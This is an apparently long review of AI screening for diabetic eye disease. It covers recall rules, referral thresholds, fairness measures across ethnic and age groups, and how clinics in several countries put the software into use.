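The cases in the table are sight-threatening, meaning serious enough for referral to hospital. Each figure covers up to eight years of follow-up, so the yearly risk is small in every group. But Black people were more than twice as likely as white people to have a delayed diagnosis. Disease rates showed no clear pattern by neighbourhood deprivation.

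### What a simple risk score changed

Pitt, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues (2025), in *A simple score-based strategy to improve equity*, looked for a fairer rule that would still save appointments. They used records of 105,083 people from the same programme and simulated the two-yearly rule by hiding every appointment that it would have removed. They counted a diagnosis made at a hidden appointment as delayed. They then built a score from a person's age, years with diabetes and ethnicity. People with four or more points would keep yearly appointments, and everyone else would come every two years.

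| Rule | Appointments | Reduction from yearly screening | Delayed diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone yearly | 432,312 | None | 0 |
| Everyone every two years | 199,776 | 54% | 1,444 (39%) |
| Risk score | 245,270 | 43% | 933 (25%) |

Using the score requires 45,494 more appointments than the two-yearly rule and prevents 511 delays, or 89 appointments for each delay avoided. Going back to yearly screening for everyone would require a further 200 appointments for each delay avoided. As with R, the choice between the rules depends on how much people value a timely diagnosis.

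The score also narrowed the gaps between groups. Pitt and colleagues compared each group's risk of a diagnosis per appointment with that of the lowest-risk group, white people over 40 who had had diabetes for less than ten years. For Black people over 40 who had had diabetes for longer, the risk fell from 3.3 times that level under the two-yearly rule to 1.6 times under the score. For South Asian people over 40 who had also had diabetes for longer, it fell less, from 3.1 to 2.2 times.

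Adding ethnicity to a model based on age, years with diabetes, diabetes type and attendance record reduced the share of diagnoses that were delayed from 32% to 27%, with almost no extra appointments. Adding blood sugar and blood pressure instead reduced it only to 31%. Ethnicity is a poor guide to retinal colour, but here it carried information about risk that the available medical measurements did not. A programme that used it would need good records of ethnicity. When Pitt and colleagues tested the score on 79,296 people in south-east London, it lowered delays from 34% to 22%, but they had to count everyone whose ethnicity was missing as white, which they admit is unlikely to be right. Giving some ethnic groups more frequent appointments also raises the dispute over whether fairness means applying the same rule to everyone or leaving everyone with the same risk.

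People invited less often may lose the habit of attending, which the simulation can't detect from the records. The estimated share of delayed diagnoses also depends on the method, since Olvera-Barrios and colleagues had put it at 56% under the two-yearly rule. The finding that the rule delays diagnosis more often for Black and South Asian people is more reliable than either percentage.

Pitt and colleagues do not describe involving patients in building the score or choosing its cut-off. They set the cut-off so that about a fifth of scores would lead to a yearly appointment. Olvera-Barrios, Warwick and colleagues (2026) report in *Cohort Profile* that the wider research programme consulted the public about AI-assisted screening, and that some people raised concerns about its accuracy across ethnic groups. But nobody appears to have asked people affected by the recall rule how many extra appointments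 they would accept for a timely diagnosis.

### A limit chosen by patients in Liverpool

Patients chose the risk limit in a Liverpool trial. *Individualised screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Broadbent, Sampson and colleagues, 2019) describes a seven-member patient and public group that took part from the design stage. Over several structured sessions, its members considered the chance of missing disease if appointments were further apart. They settled on 2.5% as the highest acceptable risk that a person would develop disease needing referral before the next visit.

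A statistical model then estimated each person's risk from the state of both retinas, age, years with diabetes, blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol. The programme gave each person the longest interval (6, 12 or 24 months) that kept the risk at or below 2.5%. People at the highest risk came every six months. The group also helped choose the risk factors and had the trial record loss of vision and need for treatment, two outcomes its members thought especially important to patients.

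The trial randomly assigned 4,534 people to these personal intervals or to yearly screening. *Safety and cost-effectiveness of individualised screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Broadbent, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that 83.6% of people with personal intervals attended their first follow-up, compared with 84.7% of those screened yearly, rates close enough to count as equivalent. Sight-threatening disease was found in 1.4% of the personal-interval group and 1.7% of the yearly group, and personal intervals required 43.2% fewer appointments.

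The trial is good evidence that patients can set a workable threshold in eye screening. It did not compare their threshold with one set by doctors, so it does not show that theirs was fairer or better. It also provides little evidence about ethnic gaps, since 94.6% of participants were white and everyone recruited was already attending screening.

A limit on risk may not narrow those gaps. Under the two-yearly rule, Pitt and colleagues put the risk of a diagnosis at each appointment at 1% for the lowest-risk group and 2.4% for Black people. Both averages are below the Liverpool limit of 2.5%, so a programme could meet that limit on average and still leave one group with more than twice the risk of another.

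By the formula, the 2.5% limit corresponds to an R of 39, well below the 89 appointments that the London score uses for each delay it avoids. People who shared the Liverpool group's values might therefore reject the score, unless they thought a smaller gap between groups was in itself worth the extra appointments. Net benefit counts every case equally and does not measure that gap, so a panel would have to discuss it separately.

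### Who sets the threshold in products on the market

The manufacturer usually sets the initial threshold in software that clinics buy. IDx-DR returns a category, not a score, so a clinic can decide which category leads to a referral but cannot move the boundaries between categories. RetCAD, a rival product, gives a score from 0 to 5. Its manufacturer divides the scale into five grades, with moderate disease starting at 2, but a clinic can see the score and choose another cut-off.

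Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tried this at a diabetes centre in north-east Germany. An ophthalmologist examined 1,716 patients through widened pupils and found that 313 had more than mild retinopathy. The researchers ran RetCAD on photographs taken without pupil drops and compared the manufacturer's cut-off with two of their own. The case numbers in the table are calculated from their reported rates. Each referral count includes 98 patients whose eyes staff could not photograph.

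| Cut-off for referral | Cases found by the software | Patients referred | Severe cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, the manufacturer's grade boundary | 188 | 369 | 13 |
| 1.02, from the Youden index | 232 | 564 | 8 |
| 0.1, the team's final choice | 250 | 766 | 2 |

Among patients with photographs, lowering the cut-off from the manufacturer's setting of 2 to the final setting of 0.1 raised sensitivity from 70% to 94% and reduced specificity from 94% to 69%. The change detected 62 more cases and added 335 false referrals, about 5.4 for each extra case. The first reduction, from 2 to 1.02, added about 3.4 false referrals for each extra case, while the second, from 1.02 to 0.1, added about 10. A panel asked to approve the final setting would need to see the higher figure, along with the six severe cases that the second reduction caught.

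Even at the lowest cut-off, the centre would have sent 55% fewer patients to an ophthalmologist than if it had sent everyone. The manufacturer's setting reduced referrals by 78% but left 13 people with severe disease unreferred.

The systems also applied a threshold for image quality. IDx-DR rejected the images of 438 patients as too poor to grade, while RetCAD marked images from 120 patients as poor but still scored them. A strict quality check avoids unreliable results, but it leaves more people needing a second visit or an examination by a doctor, so patients also have an interest in where this threshold is set.

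Poschkamp and colleagues set the final cut-off by hand, weighing local resources, the technology and the acceptable risk of missed cases. They do not describe involving patients in that decision. They recommend that clinics adjust a product once, on a representative sample, before using it. Their results come from the same patients they used to choose the cut-off, so the cut-off may perform less well on new patients. German rules do not routinely allow researchers to collect data on ethnicity, and the team could not check whether the extra false referrals affected some groups more than others.

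## Testing whether the system works equally well for different groups

A threshold that works well on average can miss more cases in one group than in another. Measuring subgroup performance can reveal such gaps, but a team first has to decide which groups to compare, which errors to count, how large a gap matters and how many patients the comparison needs.

### Why a system can't be equal on every measure

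Suppose eye-screening software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 50 people (5%) have disease that warrants a referral, and in the second, 150 people (15%) do. The software finds 45 cases in the first group and wrongly flags 95 healthy people. In the second, it finds 135 cases and wrongly flags 85 healthy people. In the first group, 45 of the 140 positive results (32%) are correct, compared with 135 of 220 (61%) in the second.

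Computer scientists have proposed more than a hundred measures of fairness. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) defines the most common ones, four of which apply directly to this example.

| Measure | What should be equal | Group with 5% disease | Group with 15% disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Share of sick people whom the system flags (sensitivity) | 90% | 90% |
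| Predictive equality | Share of healthy people whom the system flags | 10% | 10% |
| Outcome test | Share of flagged people who are sick | 32% | 61% |
| Demographic parity | Share of all people whom the system flags | 14% | 22% |

The software treats the groups equally by the first two measures and unequally by the other two. A short formula explains the conflict:

Odds that a positive is right = odds of disease × sensitivity / false positive rate

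The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the system flags. Sensitivity divided by this rate is 9 in both groups, but the odds of disease are 1 to 19 in the first group and 3 to 17 in the second. When error rates are equal but disease rates differ, positive results are therefore less reliable in the group with less disease, unless the system never flags a healthy person. For 61% of positives to be correct in the first group, as in the second, its false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 3% with no loss of sensitivity. Raising the threshold for that group can't achieve this, because it would also lower sensitivity.

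Negative results show the opposite pattern. Among people the software clears, 0.6% have the disease in the first group and 1.9% in the second.

Equal sensitivity is the best measure for eye screening because the programme exists to find disease before it destroys sight. Demographic parity is a poor fit, since it would require the software to flag more healthy people in one group or miss more sick people in the other. It still matters whether a positive result is reliable, because some patients give up a day's pay to act on it. Choosing between these measures is a value judgement, as is choosing the threshold.

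### How large a gap, and how many patients

Luo and colleagues report that AI developers often accept a difference of up to ten percentage points between groups. In a group where 122 of every 1,000 people have disease that warrants referral, a ten-point drop in sensitivity means about 12 more missed cases per 1,000 people screened. Whether that is acceptable depends on how advanced the missed disease is and how soon those people will return for screening.

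Small gaps take very large studies to detect. The table gives the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, if sensitivity is 90% in one group and lower in the other.

| Gap in sensitivity | Cases needed in each group | People to screen in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | About 200 | About 1,600 |
| 5 points | About 680 | About 5,600 |
| 2 points | About 3,800 | About 31,000 |

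The number of patients needed for testing rises steeply for rare outcomes and narrowly defined groups. Broad groups are easier to fill but can hide differences. For example, "Asian" may cover people with very different retinas and access to care. A community panel could help decide which groups to test separately if a statistician tells it how many more patients each extra group would require.

### Eight commercial systems in north-east London

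The north-east London comparison was large enough to detect small gaps between groups. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues published its full results in 2025 in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. The results covered 202,886 screening visits by 126,365 people, and 201,438 of those visits had complete grades.

The team invited 25 companies, and eight took part. Each installed its software on a secure server, and all eight systems processed the same 1.2 million images. The companies never saw the human grades, and none had used these images to develop its product. The reference standard was the programme's final human grade for the worse eye. A positive result meant that the software had found signs of disease or couldn't assess the images. The software was intended for triage, in which a human grader checks the images after a positive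 result, so a false positive would add to the grader's work but wouldn't require the patient to travel.

The researchers also decided in advance how precise their results had to be. A smaller group gives a less certain estimate, with a wider confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data). For proliferative retinopathy, the researchers wanted the lower ends of these intervals to differ by no more than one percentage point between white, Black and South Asian patients at a given sensitivity (the share of cases detected), which required about 200,000 visits. This standard makes the estimates similarly precise for each group, but it doesn't limit how far the groups' actual sensitivities may differ.

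Sensitivity for disease that warrants a referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. The table leaves out patients whose images the human graders could not grade.

| System | All | White | Black | South Asian | Under 30 | 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 96.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 97.3% | 93.7% |
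| OphtAI | 89.8% | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 97.3% | 85.2% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 79.4% | 88.9% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 87.8% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 92.3% | 82.2% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 90.2% | 76.2% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 89.8% | 81.9% |

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems performed equitably, which is well supported for advanced disease. Sensitivity was 96.7% to 99.8% for moderate-to-severe retinopathy and 95.8% to 99.5% for proliferative retinopathy. For both, each system's results typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups, although the gap reached seven points for some older patients. The small variation reported in Retinal Physician applies only to these stages.

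The conclusion is too favorable to some products when it is applied to all disease that warrants a referral. Retmarker and DRISTi found a share of these cases about seven percentage points lower in Black patients than in white patients, and OphtAI's share was five points lower. England requires its human graders to find more than 85% of such cases. DRISTi met that standard overall but not for Black patients or people under 30. NEC, EyeArt and Eyecheckup AI were well above it in every ethnic and age group, but they flagged between 40% and 70% of the patients who didn't need a referral. Some of those patients had mild retinopathy, which the software correctly detected.

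Most of the variation came from mild retinopathy with damage near the centre of the retina, which accounted for three-quarters of the cases that warranted referral. Human graders often disagree about these cases too, so some of the apparent misses may be errors in the reference standard. The consequences seem limited. Among 18,887 cases in people with good eyesight, each system missed 5 to 24 that led to an urgent referral. When the researchers also sent everyone with poor eyesight to a human grader, the lowest sensitivity rose from 84% to 87%.

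False positive rates suggest that the ethnic gaps in sensitivity have different causes in DRISTi and Remidio. DRISTi was less likely to flag Black patients than white patients, whether or not they needed a referral. Among those who didn't need one, it flagged 38% of Black patients and 54% of white patients. A lower threshold for Black patients might therefore narrow the gap in sensitivity. Remidio missed more cases in Black patients and also gave them more false positives (22%, compared with 17% for white patients), so changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

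Age may explain part of the difference. According to the study's *Supplementary appendix*, 26% of white patients screened were 75 or over, compared with 11% of South Asian patients (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers, 2025). DRISTi's false positive rate was 25% at ages 30 to 44 and 66% at 75 and over. Applying the rate for each age band to each group's age mix gives an expected gap of about 6 percentage points, but the observed gap was 16. Comparing patients of the same age would be fairer.

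Results were least consistent for older people. Seven of the eight systems were least sensitive in people aged 75 and over, the oldest of the five age groups, probably because cataracts and small pupils spoil the photographs. Human graders have the same difficulty. In two London programmes, the first grader to see the images caught 99.4% of active proliferative cases in people under 30 and 91.7% in those aged 75 and over.

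Rudnicka and colleagues found no systematic differences by sex or neighbourhood deprivation in how well the systems detected advanced disease. The evidence on deprivation is useful because people from the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods made 37% of the visits.

The study has two main weaknesses. Only 10% of the images that the first grader judged free of disease had a second check, so the reference standard may have missed some cases. The companies also chose whether to take part. Some that withdrew said they weren't confident that their software would do well on these data, so products already on the market may perform worse than these eight. The makers of IDx-DR and RetCAD were among the invited companies that did not take part.

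### Indigenous Australians

The London results may not hold for groups who barely appear in the London data. Indigenous Australians have more than five times the rate of diabetes-related vision impairment of other Australians, and almost half don't get eye screening as often as national guidelines recommend. Chia, Hersch and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, tested a system on 1,682 photographs from 864 Aboriginal patients of a community-controlled health service in Perth. Some of the researchers worked at Google Health.

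The team fixed the thresholds before the study began. It calculated that it needed 183 eyes with vision-threatening disease to show that sensitivity was above 90%, and it had 217. Three specialists reviewed each photograph until they agreed on a grade, which served as the reference standard. One retina specialist graded the same photographs for comparison.

| | Software | Retina specialist |
|---|---|---|
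| Sensitivity, more than mild disease | 98.0% | 87.1% |
| Specificity, more than mild disease | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Sensitivity, vision-threatening disease | 96.2% | 84.4% |
| Specificity, vision-threatening disease | 95.8% | 97.8% |

The software missed eight eyes with vision-threatening disease. The single specialist also missed seven of them, which suggests that those seven were hard cases.

This is good evidence that the software can read these patients' photographs at least as well as one specialist. It can't show that the software works equally well for Indigenous and other Australians, because the study had no non-Indigenous group. The main analysis also left out about a fifth of the images because the software, the specialist or the panel could not grade them. The panel graded only the photographs, which may not show all disease.

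### A handheld camera in US clinics

The last of these limits can greatly affect measured sensitivity, as the US trial of a handheld camera shows. The software checked one photograph of each eye, and a reading centre graded the same eyes in two ways. The same software results had a sensitivity of 97.3% when compared with grades from the handheld photographs alone, but 79.6% when compared with grades from wider photographs and a retinal scan. The 98.0% from Perth is comparable to the 97.3%, so a stricter reference standard might have lowered it considerably.

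*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a trial that enrolled 626 people at eight primary care sites and was funded by the system's maker. About 46% of those in the final analysis were Hispanic and 17% were Black. Measured per person rather than per eye, sensitivity was 81.5% and specificity was 82.2%. The paper reports no significant differences by race, ethnicity or sex, and describes this as a lack of inequity.

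That wording is too strong. The researchers chose the sample size to test overall accuracy, and the final analysis included only 98 Black participants. If the disease was as common among them as in the whole sample, about 38 had it, which would leave an estimate of sensitivity uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. The paper gives only p-values for the subgroup comparisons, not the sensitivities. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups were truly equal, and researchers usually call a gap significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-values for differences between men and women were 0.066 for sensitivity and 0.057 for specificity. Both are just above the cut-off, so they are weak evidence of equality.

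### What patients and staff contributed to the English test

The English researchers involved patients mainly to study opinions about AI. *What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes* (Willis, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) describes two focus groups that met online between March and June 2022, one of six people with diabetes and one of seven screening staff. The researchers drafted survey questions, partly from 12 earlier surveys, and revised them until neither group had further comments. One patient said afterwards that the group should have included someone over 65, the age range in which the software later proved least consistent.

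In a second paper with the same main title, Willis, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) report the answers of 1,577 people with diabetes and 262 staff.

| AI could work equally well across ages and ethnicities | People with diabetes | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 58% | 32% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 36% | 38% |
| Disagree | 6% | 31% |

Few patients expected AI to be less accurate for some groups, but many wanted evidence about this. After the focus groups, the researchers asked participants what people would most need to know if the programme introduced AI. The first item on the patients' list was confidence that it would work well for everyone, including "this is going to work for me". The London results partly support the staff's doubts, since whether AI works equally well for different groups depends on the product and the stage of disease.

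Black and Asian patients worried more than white patients about data security and about how AI would affect their appointments. But Asian patients scored slightly higher than white patients on trust in AI. Programmes therefore need more than accuracy figures to reassure people.

The survey probably underrepresents the people with most reason to worry. Only 4.8% of the patients who received a text message replied, and the survey was online and in English. In north-east London, white people made up 51% of respondents, compared with 32% of the screening visits in the accuracy study.

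There is little sign that this work shaped the accuracy test. The same award funded the survey and the comparison, and the award's title included "Ethnic differences in performance and perceptions", so the researchers had probably planned to compare ethnic groups before the focus groups met. The survey ran in late 2023, after the study's last screening visit. Rudnicka and colleagues thank an advisory group and mention public engagement to build trust, but they don't describe patients choosing the groups, the measure or the one-point standard. The patients helped write a questionnaire and identify what the public should be told, which is valuable but gave them little say over the test.

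The other two studies had encouraging results, though their papers describe no community role in design. The US researchers took advice on the trial's design from the Food and Drug Administration, the federal regulator. Chia and colleagues used data from a community-controlled service and call collaboration with community leaders essential for introducing the software, but they don't report such collaboration in designing the study. Engagement may have happened but gone unreported, and little is known about how the companies developed their products. Still, the London study's strengths were its diverse population, very large sample and researchers with no stake in the products. A project with an excellent patient panel but only a few dozen cases in each group could not have found the same gaps.

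### When lay people choose the fairness criteria

A panel could choose how to measure fairness even if it doesn't run the test. Luo and colleagues asked 26 people with no training in AI to do this for a model that rates credit applicants. Each participant worked one-on-one with a researcher for nearly two hours. Participants chose which characteristics to check for unfairness, matched each to a measure and set the largest gap they would accept.

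Their choices differed from common expert practice:

- Experts working with these data usually check age, gender and whether someone is a foreign worker. The participants chose six characteristics on average, and 15 of the 26 included whether the applicant had given a telephone number.
- Nobody chose demographic parity, one of the measures experts use most. The most popular choice was counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a person's result would stay the same if only one characteristic, such as age, were different.
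- Twenty people used different measures for different characteristics, and many combined existing measures into new ones.
- They were strict. For foreign workers, those who wanted equal error rates accepted an average gap of 3.2%.

The experiment shows that people without technical training can make detailed choices about fairness when they have time and explanations. It doesn't show that their choices would lead to a fairer model, because the researchers didn't build a model based on those choices. The participants also didn't have to give up any accuracy when they chose stricter fairness standards. The test data covered only 200 applicants, too few to tell a 3% gap from chance. Most participants were under 30 and nearly all had a degree.

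The results may not carry over from credit to medicine. Counterfactual fairness makes sense for a form with a box for age, but eye-screening software is often given only a photograph. Such software would pass a test that changed the ethnicity in a patient's record even if it missed twice as many cases in one ethnic group, because it doesn't use the record. Disease rates also differ between groups for reasons that a doctor must not ignore. Researchers could run a medical version of the experiment by showing patients the London table and asking which systems they would accept and how many extra false positives they would tolerate to close a gap.

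Some people may want fairness criteria that no existing measure covers. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) had 18 people describe fairness in their own words and then turn their ideas into rules that a computer could check. These included rules about which information the model may use as well as about its results. This study also used credit ratings.

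### How researchers check for bias in practice

Many health researchers don't use formal fairness measures. In *From Awareness to Action*, Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026) surveyed 73 people who work with machine learning in Dutch public health. Respondents could name more than one way of checking for bias.

| Check for bias | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis, such as rerunning a model for subgroups | 67% |
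| Analysis of demographic variables | 53% |
| Informal discussion | 52% |
| Fairness metrics | 14% |
| No measures | 12% |
| External review | 11% |

An informal check can still be useful. A table of sensitivity by ethnic group can reveal a gap even if no one calls it a fairness metric. The larger concern is follow-up, since 72% of respondents reported little or no effort to reduce bias and 81% reported little or no monitoring of fairness. Yet 84% said they would accept some loss of accuracy to make a model fairer.

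In the same survey, 64% of respondents reported at least moderate diversity among their projects' stakeholders, but 58% said their projects had defined fairness minimally or not at all. Even diverse stakeholders can't judge whether a performance gap between patient groups is acceptable if the project team hasn't specified which gap it will measure. The respondents were not a random sample and described their own work, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

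## Putting the system into clinics and watching over it

An accuracy test uses existing photographs. In everyday use, staff have to take the photographs between other jobs, explain the results and get patients who test positive to an eye doctor. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, point out that a screening programme is responsible for everyone with diabetes who is due for a test, not only those whose photographs the software can grade. Some people due for a test never get an invitation. Others have photographs that the software can't read, get their results too late or find that the eye clinic is full.

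### Google's software in Thai clinics

An early warning came from Thailand, where Google tried its eye-screening software in working clinics. Beede and colleagues (2020) observed the clinics and interviewed people there. *Planning an artificial intelligence diabetic retinopathy screening program* (Scanzera, Beversluis and colleagues, 2023) calls this the first study to observe how people used a deep learning system in a clinical setting.

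Nurses already felt overloaded before the software arrived, and they feared that it would add to their work. It did, because when it rejected a photograph as too poor to grade, a nurse had to retake it, sometimes several times. Slow internet connections delayed results, and a referral could mean a long journey for the patient.

An accuracy test wouldn't count any of this as an error. Rejecting a blurred photograph even protects the software's accuracy, but it burdens the nurse and the people in the queue. After watching the nurses at work, the researchers changed the study's rules so that ophthalmologists would assess unreadable photographs later. Users had revealed a problem that accuracy figures had missed, but the change came only after the launch, even though the nurses had predicted the extra work beforehand.

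Thailand has since used AI screening on a larger scale. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The software made referral decisions on the spot, and retina specialists also read the images as a safety check. For vision-threatening disease, sensitivity was 91.4% and specificity was 95.4%. Chen and Chen report that a Thai screening platform required staff to replace non-digital routines, track patients and coordinate follow-up for those with serious disease.

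The 2020 findings describe an early version of one product, but unreadable photographs are still a problem. Chen and Chen warn that cataracts and small pupils, which cause many of them, may be more common in groups who already have trouble getting care. They want programmes to report the share of unreadable images by site, camera, age, ethnicity and deprivation. Programmes should also decide beforehand whether a patient with an unreadable image gets a second photograph, pupil drops, a human grader or a direct referral.

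### A Chicago programme planned with clinic staff

UI Health, the University of Illinois hospital system in Chicago, serves neighbourhoods where most people belong to racial or ethnic minorities and where poverty and lack of insurance are more common than average. In the year to February 2023, its family medicine clinic saw 1,476 patients with diabetes, of whom 822 (56%) were overdue for eye screening. The clinic's doctors referred 323 patients for a diabetes-related eye examination, which patients had to book themselves after leaving the clinic. Scanzera and colleagues estimated that, of these, about 160 would book an appointment and 130 (40%) would attend.

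The team planned to install EyeArt, one of the eight systems in the London comparison. They used human-centred design, which starts from the needs and habits of a product's users, and worked through five stages.

| Stage | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Asked managers and staff what success would mean | The two departments agreed to aim for completed eye examinations |
| Observe | Watched the clinic at work | The team saw that medical assistants would carry most of the load |
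| Define | Turned the findings into requirements | Six requirements, including simple workflows and help with booking |
| Build | Drafted a workflow and a patient leaflet, then revised them after feedback | Patients would leave with an appointment, and the leaflet became simpler |
| Evaluate | Planned to count referrals and appointments made and kept | No results by the time of publication |

In the first stage, the departments disagreed about the programme's goals. Family medicine hoped to improve care, meet its quality targets and earn money from screening, while ophthalmology wanted more patients to complete a full eye examination. Clinic staff were likely to judge the programme by how much work it added. University designers led several meetings until both departments agreed to use the software to decide which patients the eye clinic should see first.

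Observation also changed the plan. Medical assistants already bring patients from the waiting room, answer messages and restock rooms, and they would now take the photographs too. The largest change was having them book the eye appointment before the patient left, so the team asked the assistants and the clinic director whether this would cause delays. To save time, doctors would explain only positive results and leave negative ones to other staff. Staff also suggested handouts for patients to read at home, and the team added scripts so that all staff would tell patients the same thing.

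The project is better evidence of staff involvement than of patient involvement. Scanzera and colleagues describe input from staff and managers but no interviews with patients, and they based the idea for handouts on what staff knew about patients. Booking at the desk helps people who would have put off calling, but patients, if asked, might have given other reasons for missing appointments.

The clinic was also buying a finished product, so the people it consulted could not change the target or the training data, but they could change how patients moved from a result to an appointment, where the clinic was losing most of those it referred. If the new routine raised referral completion by ten percentage points, about 32 more of the 323 patients would have their eyes examined. Scanzera and colleagues left measuring the change in referral completion to a later study.

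### Screening in Aboriginal Medical Services

*Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Scheetz, Koca and colleagues, 2021) describes a system installed in two hospital diabetes clinics in Melbourne and three clinics in Perth that care for Aboriginal people. The researchers also followed some patients after screening. They put the share of people screened on schedule at 52.7% among Indigenous Australians and 77.5% among other Australians.

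The researchers trained nurses, optometrists and Aboriginal health workers one at a time until each felt able to work alone. Staff took one photograph of each eye without pupil drops. The software's developers had trained it on more than 200,000 images from China. It ran offline, which avoided the connection problems seen in Thailand, and patients received a printed report at the same visit. Of the 456 people invited, 236 took part. About half of those who declined had recently had an eye test.

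| | Hospital diabetes clinics | Aboriginal Medical Services |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 174 | 62 |
| Included in the accuracy figures | 152 | 51 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 95.2% |
| Specificity | 91.5% | 70.0% |

The software's apparently much higher false-positive rate among Aboriginal patients is based on only 30 people without referable disease, nine of whom it flagged (a specificity of 70.0%). The rates that Scheetz and colleagues report for each camera imply that seven of those nine attended a single walk-in eye clinic in East Perth, the only site with a Topcon camera. At the other two Aboriginal clinics, the software wrongly flagged 2 of 15 people. The camera may explain much of the gap, or people who come to a walk-in eye clinic may have other eye problems that cause false positives. A clinic that monitored results only by ethnicity could miss both explanations, so it should also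 compare sites and cameras.

The study referred 28 people for newly found problems. Ten had signs of retinopathy, nine had photographs that the software couldn't read, and the other nine had poor vision or signs of another eye disease. Three months later, the researchers phoned each of them up to three times. They reached 15, of whom nine had seen an eye specialist.

Scheetz and colleagues report 60% adherence, but this excludes the 13 people they couldn't reach. Referral completion was between 32%, if none of those 13 attended, and 79%, if all of them did. The true figure may well be towards the lower end, because people who don't answer a researcher's calls may also be hard for a clinic to contact.

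Of the 207 patients who filled in a questionnaire, 93.7% were satisfied or extremely satisfied with the service. In interviews, staff most often said that the system was easy to use and that the immediate report was useful. Satisfaction doesn't guarantee attendance, and Scheetz and colleagues conclude that future programmes need to plan what happens after a referral.

### Do faster results bring more people to an eye doctor?

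Other studies have tested whether AI, faster results or a changed referral process helps people complete an eye examination or a referral. None tested engagement, so they can't show whether involving patients or communities raises attendance.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAIDERS trial, Rwanda | Immediate or delayed results, assigned at random | 51.5% and 39.6% attended after referral |
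| Second Rwandan study, 827 people | None | 53.4% completed their referral |
| ACCESS trial, 164 young people in the US | AI examination on the spot or usual referral, assigned at random | 100% and 22% completed an eye examination |
| US primary care clinic | Patients screened with AI or earlier patients | 55.4% and 18.7% attended after referral |

The RAIDERS trial gives the clearest evidence on speed. When results came immediately rather than later, about one more person attended for every eight referred. Suppose that software finds 87.2% of cases, as IDx-DR did in its US trial, and that people with and without the disease are equally likely to attend. At the Rwandan attendance rates, 44.9% of screened people with the disease would reach an eye doctor after an immediate result and 34.5% after a delayed one. Even with perfect software, only 39.6% would reach one after a delayed result. In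 a clinic like those in Rwanda, giving results faster could therefore do more good than making them more accurate.

Nearly half the people who got immediate results still didn't attend. The second Rwandan study reported a similar completion rate, but a single rate can't show what effect the software had.

Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran the ACCESS trial, mentioned earlier, in young people with diabetes at a single US centre. The software examined 81 of them, and the other 83 received a usual referral. Follow-up after an abnormal result is more informative than the 100% completion rate because it did require another trip, which 64% of those patients made within six months.

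Zhang and colleagues compare that 64% with 22% in the control group. The 22% matches the share of the control group who completed the usual referral, so it appears to cover everyone referred, including people with healthy eyes. People who have just heard that a test found disease have a stronger reason to complete a referral, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of a positive result.

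The results from the US primary care clinic, which served people on low incomes, are harder to interpret. Attendance roughly tripled after the clinic began AI screening, but patients with a positive AI result also got an immediate referral and several phone calls reminding them to book. Staff had only encouraged earlier patients to see an ophthalmologist or referred them without planned reminders. Scanzera and colleagues acknowledge that AI alone may not explain the increase. A clinic could cheaply test the effect of the calls by giving everyone the AI result and choosing at random who gets called.

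Chen and Chen cite a 2026 meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies and found that more people took up referrals when AI was part of the process. The studies' results varied widely, and the certainty of the evidence was low. Chen and Chen attribute much of the improvement to redesigned services and help for patients.

Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024) studied primary care clinics at Johns Hopkins Medicine, a Baltimore health system, and linked autonomous screening to better access and smaller gaps in uptake between racial groups. The result is encouraging, but the clinics weren't chosen at random, and people who are screened may still not get treatment.

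### What patients think the software replaces

Fast screening helps only if patients understand the result. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Rustam, Xie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 people with diabetes at Johns Hopkins eye clinics, just after each had their eyes photographed with a handheld camera. The camera's software screens for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor.

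| Response | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Satisfied with the AI screening | 92% |
| Comfortable with AI as part of an eye examination | 76% |
| Would trust AI more if a doctor supervised it | 83% |
| Believe doctors will always be responsible for the diagnosis | 94% |
| Agree that AI screening can replace a doctor's visit | 31% |

Rustam and colleagues see a mismatch between these answers and the purpose of autonomous screening. This could cause harm, because a patient who assumes that a doctor has checked the photographs may be too reassured by a negative result or wait for a doctor to call.

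The survey didn't test what patients understood, though. Someone can know that no doctor looks at the image and still believe that a doctor should be responsible for the diagnosis. The 69% who didn't agree that the software can replace a visit also have good reason, since the software may check for only one disease and patients who test positive are still referred to a specialist. The answers are better evidence of what patients want than of a misunderstanding.

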